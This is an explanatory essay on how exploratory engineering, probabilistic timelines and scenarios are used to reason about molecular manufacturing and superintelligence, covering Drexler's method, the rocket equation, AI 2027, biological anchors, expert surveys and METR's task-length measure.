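# Scenarios, Timelines and Exploratory Engineering: Reasoning About Superintelligence and Other Technologies Not Yet Built

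## Three tools for thinking about technology that does not exist yet

People who study technologies that nobody has built rely mostly on three tools. Exploratory engineering is the design and analysis of devices that known physics permits but no one can yet make, and it gives a minimum for what future technology could do. A timeline is an estimate of when a defined milestone will arrive. A scenario is a structured account of one way events could unfold. Since the 1980s, engineers, philosophers and forecasters have applied these tools to molecular manufacturing, the proposed use of molecular machines to build products with atomic precision. They also apply them to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

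### *Unbounding the Future*

*Unbounding the Future* (1991), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, was an early book that put stories and engineering side by side. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler and Peterson founded, keeps the text online. The first chapter contains several very short stories set after molecular manufacturing arrives. Sue Miller of Lincoln, Nebraska, pays five dollars for a spray holding 10 billion molecular devices, which rid her of a cold within hours. Some weeks later her doctor finds a throat cancer and treats it with similar devices, primed to recognise the markers on her cancer cells. A California scout troop hunts for decades-old toxic waste to earn a merit badge. In the last story, a billion tons of automated weapons appear in coastal waters around the world, and Singapore becomes a military superpower.

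After each story, *Unbounding the Future* states the technical claim behind it. The cancer story rests on the claim that the immune system already destroys most potential cancers with molecular mechanisms, and that people could build other mechanisms to catch the cancers it misses. A reader can find Sue Miller unconvincing and still examine that claim. The book says that no one knows what will happen, and that large companies use scenarios "not as forecasts, but as tools for thinking". Publishers Weekly approved of the purpose but not the execution. Its review estimated that scenarios made up two-thirds of the book, called most of them "cloying" and complained that the answers begged at least half of the book's own questions.

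### What is possible, when it arrives and how events unfold

Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit sorted technologies by whether engineers understand them well enough to calculate their behaviour, and by whether anyone can make them. Bridges and gearboxes meet both criteria. Many adhesives and lubricants meet only the second, because companies found them by trial and error. Exploratory engineering deals with devices that engineers understand but cannot yet make. *Exploratory Engineering*, a wiki entry from LessWrong, an online community concerned with reasoning and AI, says the purpose of exploratory design is to learn what a future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to make a product as in ordinary design.

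None of this predicts when a technology will arrive. The chapter *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* treats the behaviour of molecular machines as a matter for calculation, but says that timetables "can only be guessed at". Its historical examples are Leonardo da Vinci's ball bearings and Charles Babbage's mechanical computer. Both designs were workable in theory but needed parts more precise than the workshops of the time could produce. Someone who checked Leonardo's drawings in 1500 could have been right about the bearing without knowing whether the wait would be fifty years or several hundred. The length of the wait depends on what researchers choose to work on and who funds them, which calculations about bearings don't cover. Even a correct date would not show who will get the technology first or what they will do with it.

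One example of a technology that does not exist yet is a machine that does all AI research, from forming hypotheses to running experiments, without human help. According to a history by the Foresight Institute, Drexler wrote about a similar idea in 1986, which he called "Engines of Design": machine intelligence that automates scientific inquiry and engineering design.

An exploratory engineer asks whether physics allows a machine that does AI research and what minimum performance it could achieve. Human researchers are physical systems and they do AI research, so some arrangement of matter can do it. Drexler similarly argued that molecular machines are possible by pointing to the molecular machinery of living cells. This kind of existence proof tells us less than a worked-out design because it doesn't show how to build the machine. The engineer would then use components with known properties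 to calculate a lower bound on its speed or an upper bound on its cost. The result is wrong if the design breaks a physical law, if the arithmetic is faulty, or if the design lacks something that research requires. The result can still be correct if nobody ever builds the machine, and a failed search for a design does not show that the machine is impossible.

A forecaster asks when the machine will arrive, and must first define what counts as arrival. The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, uses two milestones that fall on either side of this example. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including AI research. In the group's mid-2026 update, one contributor put the chance of an Automated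 Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

If January 2030 passes without one, that author is not refuted, because the forecast left a 40% chance of that outcome. Errors in probabilities show up over many forecasts. When a well-calibrated forecaster rates events at 60%, about 60% of them happen. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. A forecast of 95% scores 0.0025 or 0.9025, so the penalty for misplaced confidence is large. But a machine that does all AI research can arrive for the first time only once, so anyone judging the forecaster has to rely on that person's record on other questions. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also conditional on development going as fast as is technically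 feasible, so a slowdown imposed by governments would leave them untested.

A scenario describes how events around the machine could go, including which company has it, who else knows and what governments do. The AI Futures Project published one such scenario, *AI 2027*, in 2025. As the group summarises it in *Our first project*, AI fully automates coding in early 2027, an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up its own improvement) follows late that year, and the story then splits into two endings.

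A scenario with sound physics and dates can still fail if one step does not follow from the one before it, or if people act in ways they never would. In the chapter *Policy and Prospects*, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit describe a scenario of their own that they call absurd, in which every political faction embraces nanotechnology without reservation until a military laboratory builds a self-copying machine that eats everything. They object that warnings were already in print and that people in free societies would argue over the dangers of any great new technology.

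Conversely, a scenario can remain worth debating after its date proves wrong. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows* recounts how the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology brought together more than 50 people to write eight scenarios, with a single guideline that they expect nanofactories no later than 2022. No nanofactory appeared by then, but the participants had taken the date as given, and their accounts of how societies would respond to one are as open to argument as before. A sceptic will object that an account is suspiciously hard to fault if it still stands when its central event fails to happen. That objection has force when the writers don't say what would count against their account.

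### Timelines as probability distributions

A full timeline forecast gives a probability that the milestone will be reached in each period, and a probability that it never will be. A single year leaves out most of this information. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the milestone has been reached, and the mode is the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years and "never". The median is the end of 2030. The mode is 2027, although the forecaster thinks there is an 82% chance that the milestone won't be reached that year.

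Forecasts of this kind usually have a mode earlier than their median, because a new technology cannot arrive before today but can be delayed for decades. The AI Futures Project gives another reason for AI: it expects computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years, which lengthens the distribution's late tail.

The difference has caused confusion. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had a median of 2027 for the intelligence explosion when the project began and 2028 by the time it was published. The scenario kept 2027 because it was still the mode and "would be annoying to change", as co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Months later, The Guardian and other newspapers compared that mode with output from a newer model run at median settings, so part of the delay they reported came from the change of statistic.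 AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explained the mistake and acknowledged that the group had not displayed its old medians very prominently. It also shows that the co-authors' forecasts differ by years. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts was December 2030, while co-author Eli Lifland's was January 2035.

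A date for human-level AI leaves out takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. Two forecasters may agree that takeoff will start in 2031, while one expects it to last six months and the other ten years. A government would have to prepare very differently for each. The AI Futures Project considers takeoff at least as important to forecast as the date, though takeoff gets far less attention.

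### Descriptive and prescriptive scenarios

A descriptive scenario sets out what its authors think could or will happen, while a prescriptive scenario sets out what they think should happen and works out the steps. The AI Futures Project has written one of each. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* called *AI 2027* a descriptive forecast and announced a prescriptive successor. That successor, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have come in 2030. The group recommends a deal among the major powers with a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

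The plan's claims would be wrong if the deal, once signed, would fall apart or leave people worse off, but not if governments simply ignored the plan. They would also be wrong if no plausible series of events led to the deal, because the scenario, though prescriptive, includes the descriptive claim that the plan is plausible enough to aim for. The stated reason for presenting the plan as a story is that many policy proposals run into difficulties as soon as someone tries to write a believable course of events in which they help.

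*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends testing a strategy against several plausible futures, because a strategy fitted to one predicted future may fail in the others.

### The people who joined the tools

Much of this work developed around transhumanism, the movement that seeks to overcome human biological limits through technology. In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier trace its modern form to the British scientists J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal in the 1920s, and credit the biologist Julian Huxley with popularising the word in the 1950s. Drexler contributed the engineering ideas in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and that year he and Peterson set up the Foresight Institute as a forum for debating the hazards. Its advisers included Stewart Brand, who wrote the foreword to *Unbounding the Future* and had helped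 found Global Business Network, a firm that taught corporations to plan with scenarios. In 1988 two students at the University of Southern California, Max More and Tom W. Bell, started the magazine *Extropy*. Its readers, the Extropians, combined transhumanism with libertarian politics, and their email list brought together people who had previously organised separately around nanotechnology, space or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them).

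The dates came largely from people who followed computing. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared an estimate of the brain's computing power with the falling price of computation to estimate when machines would match the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil based a series of popular books on similar trends. In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive within thirty years, and that humans could not predict what would happen afterward. He called that point the singularity. His argument fits poorly with scenario writing, because he gave a date but held that no one could describe what follows.

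The philosopher Nick Bostrom and other Extropians founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make room for other politics. Bostrom then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 to 2024 and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide readership. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another participant in the Extropian list, worked on AI that could rewrite its own code. The first post on the Foresight Institute's blog, in May 2000, announced a new version of his *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that year and came to regard such AI as a mortal danger. More recent forecasting groups, including the AI Futures Project, state their expectations as probabilities and revise them in public. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028,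 according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters can use all of these methods without sharing transhumanist hopes, even if they dread superintelligence.

### Points of disagreement

A technology can be physically possible but too expensive to build. *Unbounding the Future* lists flying cars and Moon colonies among the projections that had gone unrealized because of their cost. The Foresight Institute nevertheless holds that commercial and military competition will push important technologies to the limits of physical law, although no one can predict how, when or at what cost.

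An engineer can calculate the stress in a molecular gear from known mechanics. People disagree about whether any comparable theory can predict the powers and behaviour of a superintelligence, a mind more capable than its designers.

Detail may make a scenario more persuasive without making it more informative. Each added detail lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the interviewer defended detailed scenarios by suggesting that the real future will also contain many unlikely details, and Lifland agreed. *Unbounding the Future* opens one of its imagined tours, in the chapter *Bottom-Up Technology*, with the assurance that "the science isn't fiction", but a reader carried along by the story may not be able to tell which parts that assurance covers.

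How closely have past predicted dates and scenarios matched events, and does a poor record show a flaw in the tool or mistakes by the people who used it? Does publishing a prediction or plan change what happens, so that a warning about a race helps start one, or a plan for a treaty helps bring one about?

The broadest objection to these tools is that they may mainly record what their users hope for and fear, rather than yield knowledge about future technology. This objection is nearly as old as the field. Simson Garfinkel, a technology journalist, wrote in *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) that nanotechnology was "a mind set, an ideology".

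## The case for asking what physical law permits

Drexler came to exploratory engineering by designing solar sails as a student at MIT in the 1970s. These are sheets of very thin reflective metal that the pressure of sunlight would push through space. The historian Patrick McCray recounts in *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing* (2015) that Drexler made small pieces of metal film in an MIT laboratory to strengthen the proof of concept, and only later began to call this kind of work exploratory engineering. Drexler argued for it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the essay *Exploring Future Technologies*, Appendix A of *Nanosystems* (1992) and *Radical Abundance* (2013). He claims that some facts about future technology already follow from known physics, so an engineer can work them out on paper.

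### Projecting possibilities and predicting events

In the third chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argues that no one can foresee the content of new science. Anyone who could state a future discovery, and give good grounds for it, would already have made it. But a new engineering design can rely entirely on known facts. An engineer planning a bridge longer than any in existence uses what engineers already know about steel. Some designs, however, depend on science that has not been done yet. No one in 1900 could have designed a nuclear reactor, since physicists had not yet discovered the neutron or nuclear fission.

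Drexler also distinguishes projecting that a device would work if someone built it from predicting that someone will build it. The Moon landings show that a technology can be possible for decades without anyone building or using it. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard described in 1919 how to send a small payload to the Moon. Engineers in the 1930s and 1940s designed crewed Moon rockets with many features that the Apollo programme later adopted. Development waited until the early 1960s, when politicians wanted it and had the money. After the last landing, nobody went back for more than thirty years, although the technology remained available.

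Drexler thinks scientists often misjudge this kind of work because they are used to a different task. In the passages of *Radical Abundance* that make up most of Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*, he writes that scientists look for the one correct theory, so if several seem plausible, all but one must be wrong. Engineers need only one design that works, and having several is better. They also try to avoid the unknowns that scientists look for. Faced with the same problem, a scientist may see endless open questions and an engineer enough settled knowledge to do the job.

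### Why an inequality is enough

An engineer rarely needs to know exactly how strong a part is, only that its strength exceeds the load. Suppose a cable has to hold ten tonnes, a load of about 100 kilonewtons, or perhaps 120 if the estimate is off, and the strength of the metal is known only to be between 400 and 600 newtons per square millimetre. A cable with a cross-section of 1,000 square millimetres will hold between 400 and 600 kilonewtons, more than three times the load even if every estimate errs in the bad direction. The strength figures would be a poor measurement to a physicist, but they are accurate enough to show that the cable will hold. As Drexler writes in *Radical Abundance* (quoted on Goodreads), "accuracy can only be judged with respect to a purpose". In general, the design is sound if the lowest plausible strength exceeds the highest plausible load.

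The margin makes the cable heavier than it needs to be, and someone who later measures the metal properly can make a thinner one. Exploratory engineering therefore yields a lower bound on performance. Better-informed engineers can match the cautious design by copying it, and they will probably beat it.

Small doubts about many parts add up in a complicated machine. If a machine needs ten parts and an engineer is 90% sure of each, the chance that all ten work is only about 35%, assuming that the errors are independent. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky addressed this problem in his foreword to the book that became Drexler's *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006). He compared looking ahead to building "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning", and recommended supporting each step in several ways before starting on the next. If each part has a second, independent design that is also 90% likely to work,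 confidence in each part rises to 99%, and confidence in the whole machine rises to about 90%. Appendix A of *Nanosystems* has a heading on gaining confidence from "uncertainty", and this is one way to do it. An engineer who cannot tell which of several good designs is best has more reason to think that at least one will work. The gain disappears if the alternatives all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

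Design margins protect against wrong numbers but not against a kind of failure nobody thought of. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was strong enough for the steady wind pressure its designers had allowed for, but in November 1940 a moderate wind set the deck twisting until it broke. Making the deck stronger against steady pressure might not have prevented the twisting.

### The procedure

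Drexler's writings add up to a procedure with six steps.

1. Choose a function and say how well the device has to perform it. "Put a person in orbit" is definite enough for a design to fail at it. "Transform transport" is not.

2. Use only established physics. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes the rules from Appendix A. The first rejects any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics. A stricter rule rejects proposals that lack adequate support, such as any device that needs a material stronger than those that accepted physical models describe. It is not enough that no one has refuted the proposal.

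3. Choose components that are easy to analyse, even if others might perform better. For molecular machines, Nanowerk's *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* recommends stiff structures held together by strong covalent bonds, which suit standard methods of modelling. An engineer does not have to be able to model every possible arrangement of atoms, only some arrangements that are also useful.

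4. Add margins wide enough to cover the known errors of the model.

5. Check every way in which the device could fail. *Nanosystems* has chapters or sections on the jitter that heat gives to small parts, on misplaced molecules, on damage from light and radiation, and on energy lost as heat.

6. Leave aside how to make the device. An ordinary engineer could never do this, since a product that no factory can make is useless to a customer. The exploratory engineer only wants to know what the product would do. *Nanosystems* takes up the routes by which people might get to such machines separately, in its last two chapters.

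The sixth step attracts the most suspicion because it seems to assume that the hard part is solved. Drexler defends it, in a 2009 essay quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), by arguing that the same gap existed for spaceflight. In the early twentieth century nobody had the metalworking or the experience to build large aerospace vehicles, but engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of a large, well-made aluminium structure. The step is legitimate as long as nobody treats the result as a production plan.

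In practice, designers repeat these steps. Freitas and Merkle expect critics of a first design to accept components A and B but object that no one can build C, and the designers then look for a substitute for C. Software has made each round easier. In 2025 Drexler announced a free program for designing and simulating molecular machines that chemists cannot yet make (Mindplex, *Launching MSEP*, 2025).

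### Tsiolkovsky and the rocket equation

Drexler's favourite example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga who never built a rocket. His *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (Tsiolkovskiy, 1903) began with the function of carrying instruments, and eventually people, above the atmosphere. He first considered balloons. To lift one kilogram to 27 kilometres, a small balloon would need an envelope weighing 10 grams per square metre, a fifth the weight of cigarette paper. A gigantic balloon could reach that height with the load, but no balloon could leave the atmosphere.

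Then he considered a cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower, about 300 metres, firing a shell to a height of 300 kilometres. The shell would have to gain all its speed within the barrel, while gravity would slow it over a distance a thousand times longer. Everything inside it would therefore weigh about 1,001 times as much as normal during firing. No passenger and hardly any instrument could survive that. A rocket can gain the same speed over minutes.

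What remained was to find out how fast a rocket could go. Momentum is conserved, so when a rocket throws a little of its mass backward, it gains a little speed forward. The gain equals the exhaust speed multiplied by the fraction of the rocket's current mass that it has just thrown out. As the rocket burns fuel it gets lighter, and each further kilogram of exhaust adds more speed than the last. Adding up all these small gains, from full tanks to empty ones, gives the rocket equation:

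change of speed = exhaust speed × ln(initial mass / final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio inside the brackets is the mass ratio, and the final mass includes the payload, the engines and the empty tanks. The fuel's burn rate doesn't appear in the equation, and the engine's design enters only through the exhaust speed.

A rocket needs a change of speed of about 9.4 km/s to reach low Earth orbit, according to the online calculator *The Rocket Equation*. Orbital speed accounts for about 7.8 km/s of this, and most of the rest goes on overcoming gravity and air resistance during the climb. Good engines burning liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen have an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. A worked example on the New Mars forum, *Rocket Equation*, uses similar figures of 9.3 and 4.5 km/s. Dividing 9.4 by 4.4 gives 2.14, and *e* raised to that power is about 8.5, so the full rocket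 has to weigh 8.5 times as much as the empty one, which makes it 88% propellant. Such a rocket is hard to build but plausible, since the Space Shuttle's external tank was about 96% propellant when full.

With an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second, the mass ratio would have to be about 12,000. Each kilogram of payload and structure would need twelve tonnes of propellant, and no material could hold that much in a tank weighing less than a kilogram. Dropping empty stages makes each stage easier to build but doesn't make the slow exhaust workable. Two stages that each supply half the speed would each need a mass ratio of about 110, and 110 times 110 is again about 12,000. With the fast exhaust, each of the two stages would need a mass ratio of only 2.9.

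Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that known liquid fuels contained enough energy to take a rocket into space. He admitted that he had not "attempted to solve the practical problems", but he suggested several ways of keeping the rocket on course, including spinning discs, an image of the sun focused by a lens, and a plate in the exhaust. A review of *Radical Abundance* on Fourmilab credits him with showing by 1903 that a multistage rocket could reach orbit, but he published his treatment of multistage "rocket trains" in 1929.

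By Drexler's rules, Tsiolkovsky's calculation was flawed because it used a theoretical maximum where a cautious designer would have used a lower figure. He assumed that all the energy of combustion would go into the motion of the exhaust, which gave an exhaust speed of 5.7 kilometres per second for hydrogen and oxygen. With the mass ratio of 5 that he favoured, a rocket would then reach 9.2 kilometres per second, close to what orbit requires. Real engines achieve an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres per second, so the same rocket would reach only 7.1 and fall back to Earth. His broader conclusion survived because correcting the error raised the necessary mass ratio only from about 5 to about 8.5, which engineers could still build, especially in stages. If the correction had raised it to 500, his conclusion about rockets would have been false even though his equation was correct.

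### Clarke, Leonardo and the limits of the method

Arthur C. Clarke proposed in 1945 that three satellites could relay radio, television and telephone signals around the world. The farther a satellite is from the Earth, the longer it takes to circle it, and at about 36,000 kilometres above the equator an orbit takes a day. The satellite then stays over the same spot, so an aerial on the ground can point at it permanently. From that height it has a line of sight to about 163 degrees of longitude along the equator. Three satellites need to cover only 120 degrees each, so their coverage overlaps, though the regions around the poles stay out of view.

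Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) puts Clarke about 19 years ahead of events, and Tsiolkovsky 41 years ahead of the first rocket in space. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, wants more work of this kind, including studies of what large numbers of AI workers could build. But it acknowledges that it picked examples to suit its argument, and that the record might look much worse if all the failed attempts were visible. Two successes show that the method can work, but finding out how often it does would require also counting the careful designs that turned out to be wrong.

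Drexler's own test uses Leonardo da Vinci, who designed both sound and unsound machines. Later engineers found his gears sound, and like his ball bearings, they needed only better fabrication. His flying machines would have failed even with better workshops. The behaviour of gears follows from geometry and the principle of the lever, which Leonardo understood, but flight depends on how air moves around a wing, and nobody in his time had a theory of that.

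This comparison is more useful because Leonardo could, to some extent, have told which of his designs to trust without waiting four centuries. He could work out from known rules how fast one gear would turn another and check the answer on a wooden model, but he had no tested rule for how much weight a wing of a given size would carry. An exploratory engineer today can likewise ask which tested law each number in a design comes from, and whether anyone has tested that law under the same conditions.

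The computer scientist Nick Szabo, another of the Extropians, drew the boundary in nearly the same place. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, Szabo (1994) answered the common complaint that enthusiasts for molecular manufacturing only talked about it and never built anything. He replied that the complaint mistook the purpose of the work, which he compared to theoretical computer science. Theoretical computer scientists start from an abstract computer, establish which problems are easy, hard or impossible, and leave building machines to others. Theoretical applied science, a term also used in *Nanosystems*, starts instead from mature laws of physics.

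Szabo gave wormholes and a dramatic improvement in long-range weather forecasting as examples of what does not qualify. Wormholes depend on physical theory that is too new. The improvement in forecasting would need a scientific theory that no one had, so predicting it would mean predicting a discovery. Results that do qualify show that something "can" happen, and he warned against reading them as claims that it "will". He still thought they belonged in long-range planning, because planners already relied on economic and population projections with much weaker foundations. He also wanted what he called exploratory business plans, which are spreadsheets of costs and revenues for industries that do not exist yet, such as mining gold on Mars, to learn which possible technologies might be profitable.

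Drexler went further and claimed that no new discovery could invalidate the designs, since they use only thoroughly tested theories. He is right that such theories remain reliable. Engineers could still use Newton's mechanics to build bridges after relativity replaced it, because the two theories give nearly the same results at the speeds and masses involved. But the designs could still be wrong, because a designer can apply a correct law to the wrong situation or leave out an effect that the law implies. Whether Drexler's molecular machines avoid such mistakes is a separate dispute.

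### What a lower bound leaves open

Appendix A limits the aim to describing "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". Such a bound cannot show that something is impossible. Gunpowder's exhaust is too slow for spaceflight, according to Tsiolkovsky's equation, but that did not rule out every solid fuel. Chemists later found much better ones, and in 1961 the American Scout rocket put a satellite into orbit using only solid fuel. Proving that no device could ever do something requires a law that covers every possible design, such as the conservation of energy.

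The bound does not show when a technology will arrive. The economist Robin Hanson admires *Nanosystems* and thinks that little in it is likely to be very wrong, but in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* he objects that Drexler's later writing treats the technology's arrival as probably sudden, and perhaps soon. He argues that the physics is equally consistent with steady progress over a few more centuries, or with growth at a tenth of today's rate for thousands of years. Edge's *Drexler's Law* lists as Drexler's First Law the principle that technology moves toward the limits of physical law. This would show where technology is heading, though not when it will get there, and it is a generalisation about history and economics that no calculation about bearings or rockets supports.

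The method can help estimate the cost of running a machine, but not the cost of developing it. In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler adds up the raw materials and energy needed for molecular manufacturing and estimates a physical cost of roughly twenty cents per kilogram of product, after adjusting for the strength of its materials. Even if that figure is right, the research needed to build the first factory might cost a billion dollars or a trillion.

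The bound also does not identify the design people will eventually use. Clarke imagined crewed relay stations supplied by rockets, but the satellites that did the job were small and uncrewed. Drexler's early molecular factories relied on tiny self-copying machines. By 1992 he considered these needlessly complex and preferred desktop-sized factories without them. Charles Babbage planned his general-purpose computer in brass. Freitas and Merkle argue that engineers in the 1850s could have built one from telegraph relays, as Konrad Zuse did in 1941.

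Freitas and Merkle use Babbage to argue that drawing up designs early is worthwhile. They think that exploring the possibilities better would have brought the computer forward by almost a century. No one can test that, and their own account includes a case where a paper design failed to persuade. In 1878 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science considered Babbage's computer and declined to recommend building it. Its members saw what the machine would be good for, but the design was incomplete, practical problems might have stopped it working, and nobody knew the cost. Historians completed a working Babbage machine in 1991, but it was his simpler Difference Engine, so it did not settle whether the committee was wrong. Tsiolkovsky's paper, by contrast, had little influence outside Russia because few people abroad could read it.

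People also disagree about how scientists should treat a design that no one can yet test. Phoenix, who was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, says they should look for specific errors and, if they find none, answer "I don't know". He is right that a verdict of "impossible" needs a reason. But a design gains little credibility just because nobody has refuted it. It gains much more if capable people with no stake in the outcome have spent time looking for flaws, and few scientists will do that for a machine that may be a century away. Drexler himself asked for little of their time, writing in Appendix A that in an ideal world theoretical applied science would take up "only a tiny fraction" of the effort that goes into theory, experiment or engineering.

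## The case for estimating when

Many decisions depend on when superintelligence will arrive, which a lower bound on what a machine could do does not establish. If it is three years away, a government that wants safeguards has to rely mostly on the laws, inspectors and technical methods it already has. If it is thirty years away, the same government can train specialists, negotiate treaties and pay for slow research. Suppose a research programme needs ten years to produce anything, and its results will be worthless once superintelligence exists. A funder who sees a 20% chance that superintelligence comes first would discount the programme's expected value by a fifth, while one who sees an 80% chance would discount it by four-fifths.

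Waiting for clearer signs also assumes that there will be time to act once they appear, which may be wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

Forecasters argue for writing down a timeline estimate as a model with separate inputs, rather than giving only an intuitive date. Two people whose dates differ by ten years can then find out whether they disagree about the growth of computing power, the difficulty of the milestone or something else.

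### Computing power compared with the brain

The oldest method compares computers with brains. In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to do the work of a human retina, and about ten thousand times as many, or 10 trillion (10^13), to do the work of the whole brain. Extrapolating from the falling price of computation, he expected a supercomputer to reach that figure by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) used a figure of 10^16 calculations a second for the brain and predicted human-level AI for 2029.

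These two estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings. If computing power doubles every 18 months, they lead to dates only 15 years apart. Extrapolating exponential growth is attractive because a huge error about the target becomes a moderate error about the date. But a computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program, and Moravec and Kurzweil had to assume that someone would write it in time.

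Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to fill that gap in a long report in 2020. Modern AI developers train a neural network rather than writing out its abilities by hand, and training takes far more computation than briefly running the finished network. So Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She took six possible answers from biology and called them biological anchors.

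The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the total is 10^24 operations. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all the nervous systems in our ancestry, about 10^41 operations. Three more anchors assume a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and differ in how long it must act before it gets useful feedback (seconds, days or years). The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them with forecasts of computing prices, algorithmic progress and company spending. Her median was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

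The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 powers of ten apart, or more than 56 doublings, so they give very different dates even with exponential growth. The estimated date depends heavily on how the anchors are weighted, and Cotra set the weights by judgement. By most outside estimates, OpenAI used more than ten times the raw lifetime figure to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which could not do most jobs. That is evidence against the lowest anchor as it stands, but only weak evidence about the others.

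### Asking the experts

Researchers can also ask the people who build AI. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the same survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

Grace and her colleagues also asked some of the respondents when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. The two dates should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks and a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Either date quoted alone therefore reflects the wording of the question as well as the profession's opinion.

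Risk surveys have shown even larger effects. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, published estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

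The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have very good records on earlier forecasting questions. One question in its first wave, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

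A predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panellist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will vote for "rapid" and the rest for "moderate" would answer 23% while giving "rapid" no chance of winning. Another who sees a 23% chance of an explosion in AI so obvious that everyone votes for "rapid" could give the same answer. Several critics pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its report in December 2025. The critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario had AI doing half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, so panellists who expected less had no suitable option. A co-author of the report replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, and that a few thought the "slow" scenario had already come true.

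The panel's recent forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be read with the same care. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave an 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

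The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. With that included, the chance by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, which falls about halfway between the experts' dates of 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median is therefore around 2057, although medians taken across a group do not combine exactly.

### Extending a trend in what AI can do

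In March 2025 METR introduced a measure based on task length rather than comparisons with the brain. Its researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took from seconds to many hours, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fitted a curve to each model's success rate against the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is shorter. An AI with an 80% horizon of one hour may finish a one-hour task in minutes, because the hour is how long the task takes a person.

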